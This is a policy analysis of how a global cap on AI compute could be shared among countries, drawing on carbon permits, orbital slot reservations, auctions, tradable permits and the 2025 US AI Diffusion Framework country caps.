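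The EU gave away too many emissions allowances. According to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's Emissions Trading System* (2020), allowances exceeded emissions every year until 2012, especially after the 2008 recession cut production. The price collapsed, and many companies could comply for years using saved allowances. A baseline that accurately describes last year can still be far too high if demand falls.

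Companies also profited from permits they had received for free. If a permit sells for €20, a steelmaker that uses one to cover a tonne of emissions gives up the €20 it could have earned by selling it, so it has reason to pass that €20 on to customers. CE Delft's *Additional profits of sectors and firms from the EU ETS* puts the extra profits of 15 industrial sectors in 19 countries at between €30 billion and over €50 billion from 2008 to 2019. Iron and steel made the most, at €11.9–16.1 billion, followed by cement and refineries.

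Companies made €26–46 billion of the total by passing on the price of free permits. Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group that opposes free permits, commissioned the study, but CE Delft says it used cautious assumptions and allowed for sales that companies lost by raising prices. The auditors also report that many companies made windfall profits, so the size of these profits is more doubtful than their existence.

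In 2013 the EU began requiring most power companies to buy their allowances at auction, because they could easily pass the cost on to customers. Industry still received free allowances, but the EU now allocated them using benchmarks based on the most efficient producers of each product. An inefficient steelworks would no longer get more allowances simply because it had polluted more.

The results since then tentatively favour auctions. Bruegel's *Europe's emissions trading system is an ally, not an enemy* (2026) reports that industrial emissions fell by less than 9% between 2013 and 2022, compared with nearly 30% in the energy sector. Power companies had easier ways to cut, such as replacing coal, so free permits explain only part of the gap. The auditors also found that the carbon intensity of electricity fell much less in the eight poorer member states that could still give their power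 stations free permits for modernisation than it did elsewhere. Even with grandfathering, the system as a whole cut EU emissions by 14–16% between 2005 and 2020 compared with what would have happened without it, according to research Bruegel cites.

Free permits have proved hard to end. EU law calls them "transitional and exceptional", yet they still make up more than 40% of the total. Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the European Commission proposed to continue them beyond 2030 and, for industries already protected by the EU's carbon tariff on imports, to delay their removal until 2038. That would be 33 years after the system began. From 2031 companies would have to invest the full value of their free permits in cutting emissions, according to Linklaters' *EU ETS Commission publishes proposal for the revised emissions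 trading system*. The proposal is not yet law, and Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) describes a leaked compromise in November with further concessions to industry.

A cap on compute could produce much larger windfalls. If a freeze raised the rental price of an H100 by $1 an hour, the owners of 14 million H100-equivalents could earn about $120 billion more a year without adding a chip. Benchmarks would only partly fix this. A treaty could grant providers compute for each unit of service they deliver to customers, at the rate the most efficient provider needs, but nobody has a comparable unit for research.

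### Reserved positions in orbit

A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it stays over the same spot and a fixed dish can point at it. Satellites that sit too close together and use the same frequencies interfere with each other, which makes positions in this geostationary orbit scarce. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, long allocated these positions first come, first served. Once a government registered a planned satellite, those registered later had to avoid interfering with it.

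Developing countries feared that the good orbital positions would be gone before they could afford a satellite. In 1976 a group of equatorial countries claimed sovereignty over the orbit above them. The countries with satellites rejected the claim, but the ITU's members agreed to reserve some positions. A conference in 1977 planned positions for television satellites across most of the world. Two more, in 1985 and 1988, gave every member at least one position for general communications, with frequencies to cover its own territory. A country keeps this allotment no matter how long it waits to use it.

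The reservation secured a place for latecomers, but many countries have never had the money or the customers to use their allotments. A satellite that serves only one small country is rarely profitable. The plan also covers only certain frequency bands. The busiest commercial bands stayed first come, first served, so the established operators gave up fairly little.

A compute treaty could copy this by reserving a tenth of the cap for equal national minimums and dividing the rest by existing holdings. Under a cap of 20 million H100-equivalents, each of the 193 UN members would be guaranteed about 10,400, enough to train a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 within two weeks. The United States would keep about 12.6 million from the part based on existing holdings. It would find this division far easier to accept than equal shares per person, and India would find it far harder for the same reason.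 Latecomers should also insist on a percentage of the cap rather than a fixed number of chips, which would become a smaller share of the total if governments later raised the cap.

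## Shares by need, auction or trade

Governments could also divide a cap according to each country's needs, or auction permits. With any method, they would have to decide whether holders could resell their permits. If resale is unlimited, the final distribution of chips may be very different from the original one.

### Need, and who would judge it

A quota based on need gives more compute to countries with more people to serve, more disease, more research to do or lower incomes. Counting researchers would help China and the rich countries, while counting untreated illness would help much of Africa. None of these criteria directly measures a need for chips, since a country with many sick people may need nurses far more than data centres.

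A panel could judge each country's need case by case. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends a similar approach for shared public computing facilities, which would give priority to uses in the public interest under transparent criteria and independent review. A facility can examine a malaria laboratory's application and withdraw access if the laboratory uses the computing power for something else. Enforcing the approved use would be much harder with national quotas, because a government that already had its chips could use them for other purposes. Case-by-case review would also favor governments with the most experts, because they would write the best applications.

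A fixed formula leaves less to judge, but governments would have to agree on the weights. One simple version combines population with economic output, which stands in for the businesses and services that would use AI:

quota = global cap × [w × share of world population + (1 − w) × share of world output]

Here w is the weight on population, between 0 and 1. The table applies the formula to a cap of 20 million H100-equivalents, using rounded shares of world output at market exchange rates.

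| Country | Share of population | Share of output | Quota if w = 0.75 | Quota if w = 0.5 | Quota if w = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.2% | 26% | 1.9 million | 3.0 million | 4.1 million |
| China | 17.0% | 17% | 3.4 million | 3.4 million | 3.4 million |
| India | 17.8% | 4% | 2.9 million | 2.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Nigeria | 2.9% | 0.3% | 450,000 | 320,000 | 190,000 |
| Germany | 1.0% | 4% | 350,000 | 500,000 | 650,000 |

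India gets about 50% more than the United States with the first set of weights and about a third as much with the last. The choice of weights does not affect China's allocation, because its shares of population and output are equal. Each percentage point of weight moved from population to output gives the United States about 44,000 more H100-equivalents.

The definition of output matters just as much. Adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries reduces the American share of world output to about 15%. With equal weights, this adjustment alone would cut the American quota from 3.0 million to 1.9 million.

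The International Monetary Fund uses a formula like this for its members' quotas, which help determine their contributions and votes. It gives output a weight of 50% and divides the rest among trade openness, economic variability and currency reserves. Members treat the result as a guide. In 2023 they agreed to raise every quota by the same percentage, although the formula would have given China about twice its actual share. Governments might also depart from a compute formula if they disliked its results.

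Economic output is also a poor measure of need, because quotas based on it would give more to countries that can already afford chips. A treaty could instead set quotas by population and count every person in a low-income country twice. But a country whose average income rose just above the low-income line would lose about half its quota. A sliding scale would avoid the sudden loss, though countries would still lose compute as they grew richer.

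### Selling permits to the highest bidder

A treaty body could auction permits every year, each allowing its holder to run one H100-equivalent. Companies would bid what the permits were worth to them, so nobody would have to judge need.

Bids depend on wealth as well as need. In June, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute this year, out of almost $1 trillion that companies and governments worldwide would spend on data centres. If bids followed the same proportions, American companies would win about two-thirds of the permits, close to the present American share.

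A company planning a large cluster may have no use for half the permits it needs. Combinatorial auctions address this by accepting bids for whole packages. Salmon (2025), in *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute*, describes a plan to use them for renting out chip time, involving the company of Paul Milgrom, who won a Nobel Prize for work on auction design. A bidder could ask for an uninterrupted stretch of time, or accept older chips for more hours at a lower price. Permits could be sold the same way, which would make the auction more efficient but not more equal.

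Any redistribution would have to come from the auction revenue. If permits sold for $1 per chip-hour, a cap of 20 million chips would raise about $175 billion a year. Divided equally, that is $21 for every person in the world and about $5 billion a year for Nigeria. Nigeria would get the same amount if the treaty gave it an equal per-person share of the permits and it rented them all out at that price. Under an auction, governments would therefore argue over how to divide the money instead of the chips. They could just as easily return the revenue in proportion to past holdings, in which case the United States would get back about $126 billion a year.

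In Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, countries cap the production of robots and compute, then auction permits that "can be freely traded". The revenue pays for a "Citizen's Dividend". Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), who quote the passage in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, consider this equivalent to taxing capital and giving everyone a basic income. Evasion would be relatively hard, because companies must buy permits before they build. But the plan would spread only the income, and a few owners would still hold the chips. A reader's comment on *job less utopia macroeconomics in the age of agi*, an online essay, adds that the dividend is smaller for non-Americans than for Americans, which the AI Futures Project apparently thought more plausible than equal payments.

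### Permits that cost more for riskier developers

Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article that the World Economic Forum published in February 2026, would spend auction revenue on poorer countries. The proposal is the author's own and not the Forum's. It works as follows:

1. A regulator decides which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and signs of capability.
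2. It caps the total compute for those runs over a set period.
3. Developers obtain tradable permits for units of compute.
4. Independent evaluators give each developer a risk multiplier, which raises or lowers the number of permits it needs.
5. Random audits and rising penalties make cheating more expensive than complying.

Suppose a careful developer has a multiplier of 0.8 and a careless one has 1.5. For a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the first would need permits for 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the second for 1.5 × 10²⁷. Spending on security could therefore pay for itself by reducing the permits a developer needs.

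The revenue would fund audit capacity, evaluation infrastructure and other safety-related public goods in countries that lack them. Christoph has in mind the emerging economies of Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America, which would otherwise have to depend on foreign systems or pay for an unrealistic degree of self-sufficiency. Countries could also recognise one another's audits so that developers would not have to repeat them. But the article gives no formula for dividing the money and sets no national quotas, so a country could get well-trained auditors without getting any chips.

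Christoph argues for regulating compute because it is a physical quantity, while judging a model's capabilities is subjective. But the risk multiplier brings much of that judgement back. If evaluators gave every developer a multiplier of 0.5, the same permits would cover twice as much training, so the limit on actual FLOP would depend on how strict the evaluators were. Christoph acknowledges other problems, including developers splitting their work to stay below the thresholds and governments using the monitoring to spy on private companies.

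### Why trade makes a cap cheaper

Suppose countries A and B each have permits for 100,000 H100-equivalents, and both can rent out an H100 for $2.74 an hour, a recent price reported in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). In A, the chip, building and electricity cost $2.00 an hour, so each permit earns $0.74 an hour. Costs in B are 20% higher, at the top of the range Lokshin found between countries. That brings them to $2.40 an hour, so each permit there earns $0.34 an hour.

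If B leases its permits to A for $0.54 an hour, each country gains $0.20 an hour per permit. Over a year, leasing all 100,000 permits gains each country about $175 million and saves the world $350 million. The total number of chips stays within the cap.

Economists like tradable permits because the permits tend to end up where they are worth most, regardless of who gets them first. If the treaty had given A all 200,000 permits, A would have run the same chips and B would have received no money. The first allocation determines who gets paid, so governments can in principle choose a fair one without wasting compute. This depends on low trading costs and a competitive market, and a few very large buyers could hold the price down.

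Poor countries that cannot yet fill their quotas would benefit most from leasing out their permits, because they could use the income now to build power stations or train engineers. But leasing can also concentrate chips in one country, as in the example, where country A ends up with all of them.

### Bornstein and Bedi's trading system for companies

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a detailed trading system for AI companies to reduce pollution and help academics and small companies compete. The system does not divide compute among countries and is not designed to prevent a catastrophe.

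Under Bornstein and Bedi's proposal, companies that use more than a set number of FLOP would have to join an allowance trading system. Each year a governing body would give them allowances in units of power, such as one megawatt, to use for customer inference. Companies could sell spare allowances or save them for later, and would face harsh penalties for using more than they held. Training would be exempt, because Bornstein and Bedi fear that capping all AI development would be unrealistic and damage research.

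The number of allowances comes from a formula used in carbon markets:

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

- Output is the number of FLOP the company uses. For a steelmaker in a carbon market, it would be tonnes of steel.
- The benchmark is the power an efficient company needs for each FLOP. Existing carbon markets base theirs on 90% of average efficiency or on the best 10% of producers.
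- The assistance factor is normally 1. Regulators could raise it to reward clean energy, or lower it to punish past violations or monopolistic behaviour.

If two companies each produce 100 units of output and the benchmark is one allowance per unit, each gets 100 allowances. A company that needs 0.8 units of computing power per unit of output uses 80 allowances and can sell 20. One that needs 1.25 must buy 25 more or serve fewer customers.

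Bornstein and Bedi would give the allowances away because they expect companies to move abroad if they had to buy them. They call this "AI leakage", after the carbon leakage that governments cite to justify free permits in the EU and elsewhere. They also reject giving every company the same number, because OpenAI would have to turn away many of its users while a small firm had allowances to spare. The leakage argument would be weaker under a worldwide treaty, because companies would have few places to move.

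Their mathematical model is simple. A company chooses how many FLOP to use, x. More FLOP improve its model's performance, but with diminishing returns, and each one costs an amount a. The company maximises

−1/xᵏ − ax

where k describes how quickly extra FLOP improve performance. The best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). If allowances trade at a price b per FLOP, every FLOP the company uses is also one it could have sold, so its real cost is a + b. The best choice becomes x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)), which is always smaller when b is positive.

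With k = 1 and both costs at 0.01, for example, the company cuts its use from 10 units to about 7.1. The number of free allowances doesn't affect this choice, only whether the company buys or sells. The company is better off than before if it receives free allowances for more than about 8.3 units. Bornstein and Bedi use this kind of result to argue that trading could cut computation and still benefit the companies taking part.

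However, the model takes the price of allowances as given. If every company were identical and received 10 units, all would want to sell and none to buy, so the price would fall to zero and they would go back to using 10. The model therefore shows that a positive price reduces computation, but not that the proposed system would create one.

The allocation formula makes this problem worse. A company that exactly meets the benchmark can double its computation and receive twice as many allowances once its output figure reflects the increase. Without a separate ceiling on the total, the system limits power per FLOP more than it limits FLOP, so it might make AI cleaner but would not work as a global cap.

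Efficiency is also less clearly a benefit in a treaty about dangerous AI. Bornstein and Bedi admire the Chinese company DeepSeek for matching frontier models with far less computing after American export restrictions. An environmental regulator would welcome this, but a safety regulator would worry that better algorithms were weakening the cap. A power benchmark would also favour countries with the best chips. If regulators set it at the level of SpaceXAI's Memphis site, Huawei's less efficient Horinger site would get about 41% of the allowances it needed.

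### How resale could rebuild a concentration

Under equal shares per person, the United States would have permits for 840,000 H100-equivalents. To keep running the 14 million it has now, it would need to lease permits for about 13.2 million more. At $1 per chip-hour, that would cost about $115 billion a year, roughly a sixth of what the Carnegie Endowment expected the largest American technology companies to spend on compute in 2026. Other countries would have about 13.2 million permits to spare because they have far fewer chips than their quotas allow, so equal shares with unlimited resale could leave every chip where it is today.

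China might refuse to lease anything to a rival. Even then, if all the other countries leased out their unused permits, the United States could reach about 13 million.

Letting countries resell their shares would work well if the treaty existed to share the income from AI. Poorer countries would receive a large and fairly regular payment, and nobody would have to move any hardware. But if the cap exists to prevent any country or company from gathering enough compute to build something dangerous, resale would defeat that purpose. Buyers would bid based on what they could earn from the compute, and the developer closest to a dangerous system may well be willing to pay the most.

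Trade in local pollutants raises a similar problem. When the United States planned to let power stations trade permits for mercury, critics warned that plants buying many permits could create "hot spots" of pollution nearby, even as the national total fell. AI may be more prone to this kind of concentration. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains, cites research by Korinek and Vipra showing that economies of scale in compute, data and talent push the market for large AI models towards concentration. If everyone were given a share of capital, Growiec and colleagues would similarly forbid people to transfer or accumulate the shares, because otherwise the policy would stop reducing inequality.

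### Limits on what buyers can hold and do

A treaty could limit how many permits one buyer may hold. American regulators did this with mobile phone spectrum in the 1990s, then dropped the fixed cap in 2003. For compute, the limit would have to be very low. To make a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP take a year at half of peak speed, the treaty would have to limit each developer to about 325,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.6% of a total cap of 20 million. OpenAI has about five times that many. Regulators would also have to stop companies from evading the limit through subsidiaries or friendly firms.

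Limits on sellers would have less effect. Under equal shares, even if no country could lease out more than half its quota, the United States could still collect about 10.4 million permits, more than half the world total.

Governments could allow leases of compute permits but forbid permanent sales. Poor countries would then keep their claim to future compute and could raise the price or change customers when a lease ended. Short leases do not prevent dangerous training, though. A developer that leased enough permits for three months could finish a very large run and keep the model after returning the permits. A government that depends on income from leases also has a reason to overlook misuse.

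The most promising fix is probably to issue separate permits for training models and for running them (inference). Countries could trade inference permits freely, while training permits would stay with their first holder or need approval for each sale. This is almost the reverse of Bornstein and Bedi's system, which caps inference but not training. Gan cites research finding that cloud providers can tell training from inference, but notes that it is harder to distinguish safety research from research that makes models more capable.

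The restriction would have to cover a company's whole stock of chips. Gan quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". Suppose a company has a million unrestricted permits and uses half to serve customers and half for training. If it leases 500,000 inference-only permits, it can move its customers to those and double its training without misusing any leased permit. A separate ceiling on training would prevent this.

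Inspectors would also need to check whether each inference job fed into training. The logs that Dean and Larsen propose would record this, and a regulator that trusted them could then charge those jobs to the training account. Even if training and inference were perfectly separated, large holders would keep the advantage in AI workers that Parrack describes.

Hardware could enforce part of the separation. Sastry and colleagues list physical limits on the connections between chips as a possible way to enforce compute caps. Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so slow connections would badly hinder it. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* similarly argues that hundreds of small chips combined are a poor substitute for one H100 because of delays and limited memory. But the largest models need several chips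 even to answer questions, so connections slow enough to prevent training could also make those models slower and more expensive to run.

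## Shares by political trust: the US country caps of 2025

The United States has come closer than any other country to setting national limits on compute. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, it issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which capped the number of advanced AI chips that most countries could buy. The caps were export restrictions imposed by one supplier country, not quotas agreed among countries, but they are the only worked example of dividing chips by political trust. The next administration dropped them four months later, before companies had to comply.

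### Three groups of countries

The framework required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, including chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan with American technology. How easily a buyer could get chips depended on its country. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the text in a public database of AI laws, shows three groups:

- Eighteen partners could buy without a numerical limit. They were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.
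- Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, would normally get nothing. The same applied to Macau and to companies with a parent in any of these places.
- All other countries, about 150 of them, had a cap. This middle group included India, Brazil, Nigeria, Poland, Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

BIS, the US export-control agency, measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. BIS capped each middle-group country at 790 million TPP in total for 2025 through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s.

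| Limit | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025–27 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country cap after government assurances | up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| Approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

Under BIS's *§ 742.6 Regional stability* (2025), officials would by default approve sales within a country's cap and refuse any beyond it. Only chips licensed from 2025 onwards would count toward the cap. This was a mild form of grandfathering, because a country that had bought early could keep its old chips and still use the full cap.

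Small orders needed no licence and did not count towards the country's cap. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the overwhelming majority of chip orders were in this category, especially those from universities and medical institutions. The yearly limit on exempt orders applied to the ultimate parent company, so a firm could not raise its limit by setting up subsidiaries. But ten unrelated buyers that each used the full exemption for three years could together have imported 51,000 H100-equivalents, as many as the cap allowed.

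### Higher limits for approved companies

Companies could apply for approval to build data centres beyond the country caps. A company from any country not under embargo could seek approval for a particular country, where its limit would rise from 40,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. Companies from the United States and the 18 partners could seek worldwide approval, which would let them place up to 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country and up to 25% in the group as a whole.

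American companies with worldwide approval also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. This would probably not have forced many of them to move chips back, since the main American cloud companies own about 16 million H100-equivalents today and the United States contains about 14 million. The requirement served more to prevent a future move abroad, for example to countries where electricity is cheaper or faster to get.

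BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that approved companies' chips would not count against the host country's cap. The five largest American owners held about 71% of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If all five had won approval, 7% of their chips would have been about 750,000, or 15 times the host country's cap. The caps therefore mainly limited companies that the US government had not approved, many of which would have been local.

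To be approved, a company had to meet American federal security standards, keep windows out of its server rooms, count its chips for BIS twice a year and have no ties to the Chinese military. It also had to end any dependence on advanced Chinese AI chips and networking equipment. A Gulf firm that wanted 320,000 American chips would therefore have had to give up the main alternative supplier.

### The same cap for Iceland and India

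The cap took no account of population, income or need. The table shows what a cap of 50,000 H100-equivalents would have meant in five middle-group countries, and compares it with the share each country would get if today's world total of 20 million were divided equally per person.

| Country | Population | People per H100-equivalent at the cap | Cap compared with an equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
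| Iceland | 400,000 | 8 | 52 times as large |
| Costa Rica | 5.2 million | 104 | 4 times as large |
| Poland | 37 million | 740 | 56% |
| Nigeria | 240 million | 4,800 | 9% |
| India | 1.48 billion | 29,600 | 1.4% |

Iceland could have had 3,700 times as much compute per person as India, and three times as much as the United States has now. Countries with fewer than about 21 million people could have had more than an equal share, if they had the money and electricity to use it. A country the size of Costa Rica would have had little reason to object to the size of its cap, though it might have objected to being on the second list.

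The caps were also generous in total. About 150 caps of 50,000 H100-equivalents add up to 7.5 million, probably more than existed worldwide in January 2025. The framework limited how much compute any one country outside the trusted group could accumulate. It would not have worked as a global cap, and its designers did not intend it to.

That limit would have tightened quickly. When the framework appeared, 50,000 H100-equivalents was about 1% of the world's stock, but it will be less than 0.1% by the end of 2027 if the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year. BIS scheduled regular increases for approved companies but none for countries, so American approval would have become more valuable each quarter.

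### How Washington judged trust

The White House said the 18 partners had strong protection for technology and technology sectors that fitted American security and foreign policy interests. Being a military ally was neither necessary nor sufficient for inclusion, since neutral Ireland was on the list while Poland and 18 other NATO members were not. The list included ten of the European Union's 27 members. The regulation set no criteria that a country could meet to join.

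Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* infers three aims from the design. Washington wanted to keep the training of frontier models in the United States and trusted countries, and to deny China advanced chips. It also wanted other countries to depend on American technology and standards before China could make enough chips to offer them an alternative. Given this third aim, "trust" only partly describes the principle, which rewarded commercial loyalty as well as good security.

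If the purpose of limiting compute is to keep dangerous systems away from careless or hostile actors, dividing it by trust has an advantage over the other methods, because a country's security practice is more relevant than its population or past purchases. A country with poorly secured data centres adds to everyone's risk, however many people live there. The difficulty is finding someone to judge which countries can be trusted. In this case the judge was the United States, which held the most chips and was home to the companies that sell them.

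### The defenders' case

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in a BIS press release that the framework would keep frontier training infrastructure in the United States and closely allied countries while spreading American AI around the world. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo argued in the same release that it balanced security risks against allies' wish to share in the benefits.

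The caps alone would have achieved only part of this, because a country with 50,000 H100s running at half of peak speed could complete a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's in a little over seven months. Other provisions supported the caps by requiring approved companies to get separate permission to train the most advanced closed models outside the trusted countries, and to protect such models against theft.

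A stronger defence is that the caps replaced open-ended discretion with a published number. Many countries in the Middle East and Central Asia had needed licences for advanced chips since 2023, with no assurance of how many they would get. Under the framework they could expect approval for the first 50,000 and knew how to get more. BIS called the framework a three-year roadmap that would give industry predictability. A government planning a national data centre might well prefer a modest entitlement to a chance of a large one.

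The White House also said it had spent ten months consulting industry, members of Congress and foreign partners. Those talks may have shaped the framework, but the capped countries had no vote on it and no part in the yearly review that would set later caps. BIS would conduct that review with the US Departments of State, Energy and Defense.

### Objections and withdrawal

The framework took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had 120 days to comply with most of it and a year to meet the main security standards. The delay gave opponents time to organise and the new administration time to change course.

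The European Commission immediately objected to the limits on some EU members and argued that the whole EU should be able to buy American chips freely. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reported that Poland and the Baltic states, which are on NATO's border with Russia and among the alliance's most committed members, felt bitterly slighted. Rhodium Group thought the caps and ratios went against market logic in some cases and would become outdated as AI changed.

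Industry objected to losing sales. Nvidia called the framework misguided, and Microsoft warned that countries in the second group would turn to China for chips. That warning was premature, since CSIS judged Huawei to be one or two generations behind in performance and unable to fill the gap in the short term. It was more plausible over several years, because a government that expects to reach its cap in 2027 has reason to start looking for another supplier in 2025.

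In May 2025, the week companies were due to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework. The agency promised a formal repeal and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The Trump administration said that the framework would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. BIS's public record (2025) contains only 67 comments, so direct lobbying and diplomacy probably mattered more than the official consultation.

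The formal repeal took another 18 months. In April 2026, Covington's *US Commerce Department revises license review policy for exports of certain advanced* (2026) described a worldwide licence requirement that was still in the regulations, though officials enforced it only for some destinations. Exporters were unsure which older controls had survived. In June, BIS had to clarify that companies with a Chinese parent still needed licences wherever they were located, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) explains.

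### Deals instead of caps

After May 2025, how much a country could buy depended much more on what it could negotiate. That month the United Arab Emirates reached a preliminary agreement that, according to press reports, would let it import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, ten times what the old cap allowed over three years. In return, the Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. In November 2025 Washington approved up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each for one Emirati and one Saudi company. A Blackwell chip is more than twice as fast as an H100, so these smaller approvals also exceeded the old cap.

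Both Gulf countries could offer money and energy on a scale that few others could match. Nigeria had the same cap as the Emirates under the framework, but it has far less to bargain with. Under case-by-case deals, the division of chips depended less on political trust and more on what a country could offer, although trust still limited how much any country could get.

The administration also began to promote exports. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* ordered a national effort to spread American AI technology and standards. In April 2026 the Commerce Department invited companies to propose export packages, and aimed to decide on each within 60 days of receiving a complete proposal. No country had a guaranteed amount under this programme.

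The rules loosened even for China, the main target of the original controls. The framework had kept a presumption that officials would refuse it advanced chips. In January 2026, BIS (2026) switched to case-by-case review for chips up to about 1.3 times the H100's speed, provided that their memory bandwidth was also below a limit. This covers Nvidia's H200.

### The November 2026 rule

The replacement arrived on 16 November 2026 and took effect three days later. Morrison Foerster reports that it removes most of the Diffusion Framework, including the controls on AI models, and adds two new restrictions.

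The first concerns remote access. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100-equivalents) to companies from China or another embargoed country. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several connected sites. The rule depends on who uses the chips, so it covers rented ones.

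The effect could be large, because ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent roughly one million H100-equivalents abroad. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Their owners can fairly complain that they built under different rules, though BIS disputes the legality of some earlier arrangements.

The second restriction requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that BIS believes chips sent to these countries carry a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" to forbidden buyers. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region, is suspected of passing Nvidia chips to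 China. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Amazon can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian rival has to apply for one.

Malaysia's treatment shows how unstable this kind of share can be. The United States capped it at 50,000 H100-equivalents in January 2025 and dropped the cap in May. *White House pursues multilateral approach AI leadership* (Mintz, 2025) describes how Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States that October and promised not to impose bans or quotas on critical minerals. Thirteen months later Malaysia needed licences again, this time with no published number it could count on.

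### What one supplier can and cannot do

The main advantage of limits set by one supplier is speed. BIS issued both rules in a form that let them take effect before it had considered public comments, and no foreign parliament had to ratify them. The 2026 rule may also have skipped the usual drafting, since a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations suggested to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that BIS had not written it, which would be very unusual. A government might need to act that fast if AI suddenly became much more dangerous.

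The power to impose such caps depends on having almost no competitors. Rhodium Group identifies an American monopoly on the mass production of advanced AI chips as the crux of the strategy. That monopoly is mostly intact, since Huawei's output is still tiny beside Nvidia's. But every cap gives the countries it limits a reason to help a competitor grow. Because the caps never applied, there is no evidence of how strong that effect would have been, or of whether the caps would have slowed smuggling or kept frontier training in trusted countries.

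The US caps do show how easily a quota system can be reversed. One change of president ended a system that was meant to run for three years, and nobody outside the United States could prevent it or claim compensation. A country deciding whether to spend billions on power stations and data centres needs to know that the rules will outlast an election. Scheduled reviews would address the objection, which defenders might raise, that technology moves too fast for fixed rules and that a treaty specifying 50,000 chips would soon be obsolete.

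The lack of consent matters most for a global cap. The United States asked other countries to accept limits while leaving its own total free to grow, and the requirement that American companies keep half their compute at home would have protected its lead. China, which would have to be part of any serious agreement, was in the group that was allotted nothing. A treaty could not copy the list of 18 partners, because each large power would want its own allies on it.

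The standards for approved companies would be easier to reuse. They described what a trustworthy data centre had to do, and an Indian company could meet them just as a German one could. An international body could apply similar standards to every country and allow more compute where inspectors found good security. China could at least consider such a system if it did not require data centres to drop Chinese suppliers and if American data centres had to pass the same inspections.

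## Phased reduction: how long, how fast and by what route

Most ways of dividing a global cap would require the largest holders to reduce their share of the world's compute, and a treaty would have to set the pace. The feasible pace depends largely on how fast the cap grows. If it rose as quickly as the world's compute has been rising, a country with three-quarters of the total could fall to a small share in about three years without giving up any chips. Under a constant cap, the same reduction would probably take more than a decade unless owners sold, sealed or destroyed working hardware.

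### Contraction and convergence

In the early 1990s the Global Commons Institute, a small climate campaign group in London, proposed "contraction and convergence", a formula for moving gradually from unequal national shares of emissions to equal ones. World emissions would contract to a safe level, while each country's share would converge to an equal share per person by an agreed date. India promoted the idea, and official advisers in Germany and Britain discussed it favourably, according to *C&C in Garnaut Report*, an extract from an Australian climate review. A transcript in *Cambridge Programme for Industry* records an American delegate at UN talks calling such proposals "elements for the future". Governments never adopted the formula, and under the 2015 Paris Agreement each country chooses its own target.

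Applied to compute, the formula is:

quota = C(t) × [(1 − w(t)) × present share + w(t) × target share]

C(t) is the global cap in year t. The present share is the country's share of compute at the baseline date. The target share could follow any principle, though GCI used equal shares per person. The weight w(t) rises from 0 to 1 over the transition period. When w reaches 0.5, a country that began with 75% and must end with 4% may hold 39.5% of the cap.

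The path matters as well as the end date. *Distribution of a Global CO2 Budget* (Wittmann and Wolfsteiner, 2023) sets out the mathematics of the common convergence formulas. The formula above always starts from the baseline share, whereas GCI's original starts each year from the previous year's share, so its reductions compound. If the weights rise evenly over ten years, the country with 75% would still have 39.5% after five years under the baseline version, but only 15% under GCI's. Under a cap of 20 million H100-equivalents, the difference is about 5 million. Wittmann and Wolfsteiner prove that either version can reproduce the other with different weights, but a treaty that promised only "linear convergence over ten years" would still invite a serious dispute, because it would specify neither the version nor the weights.

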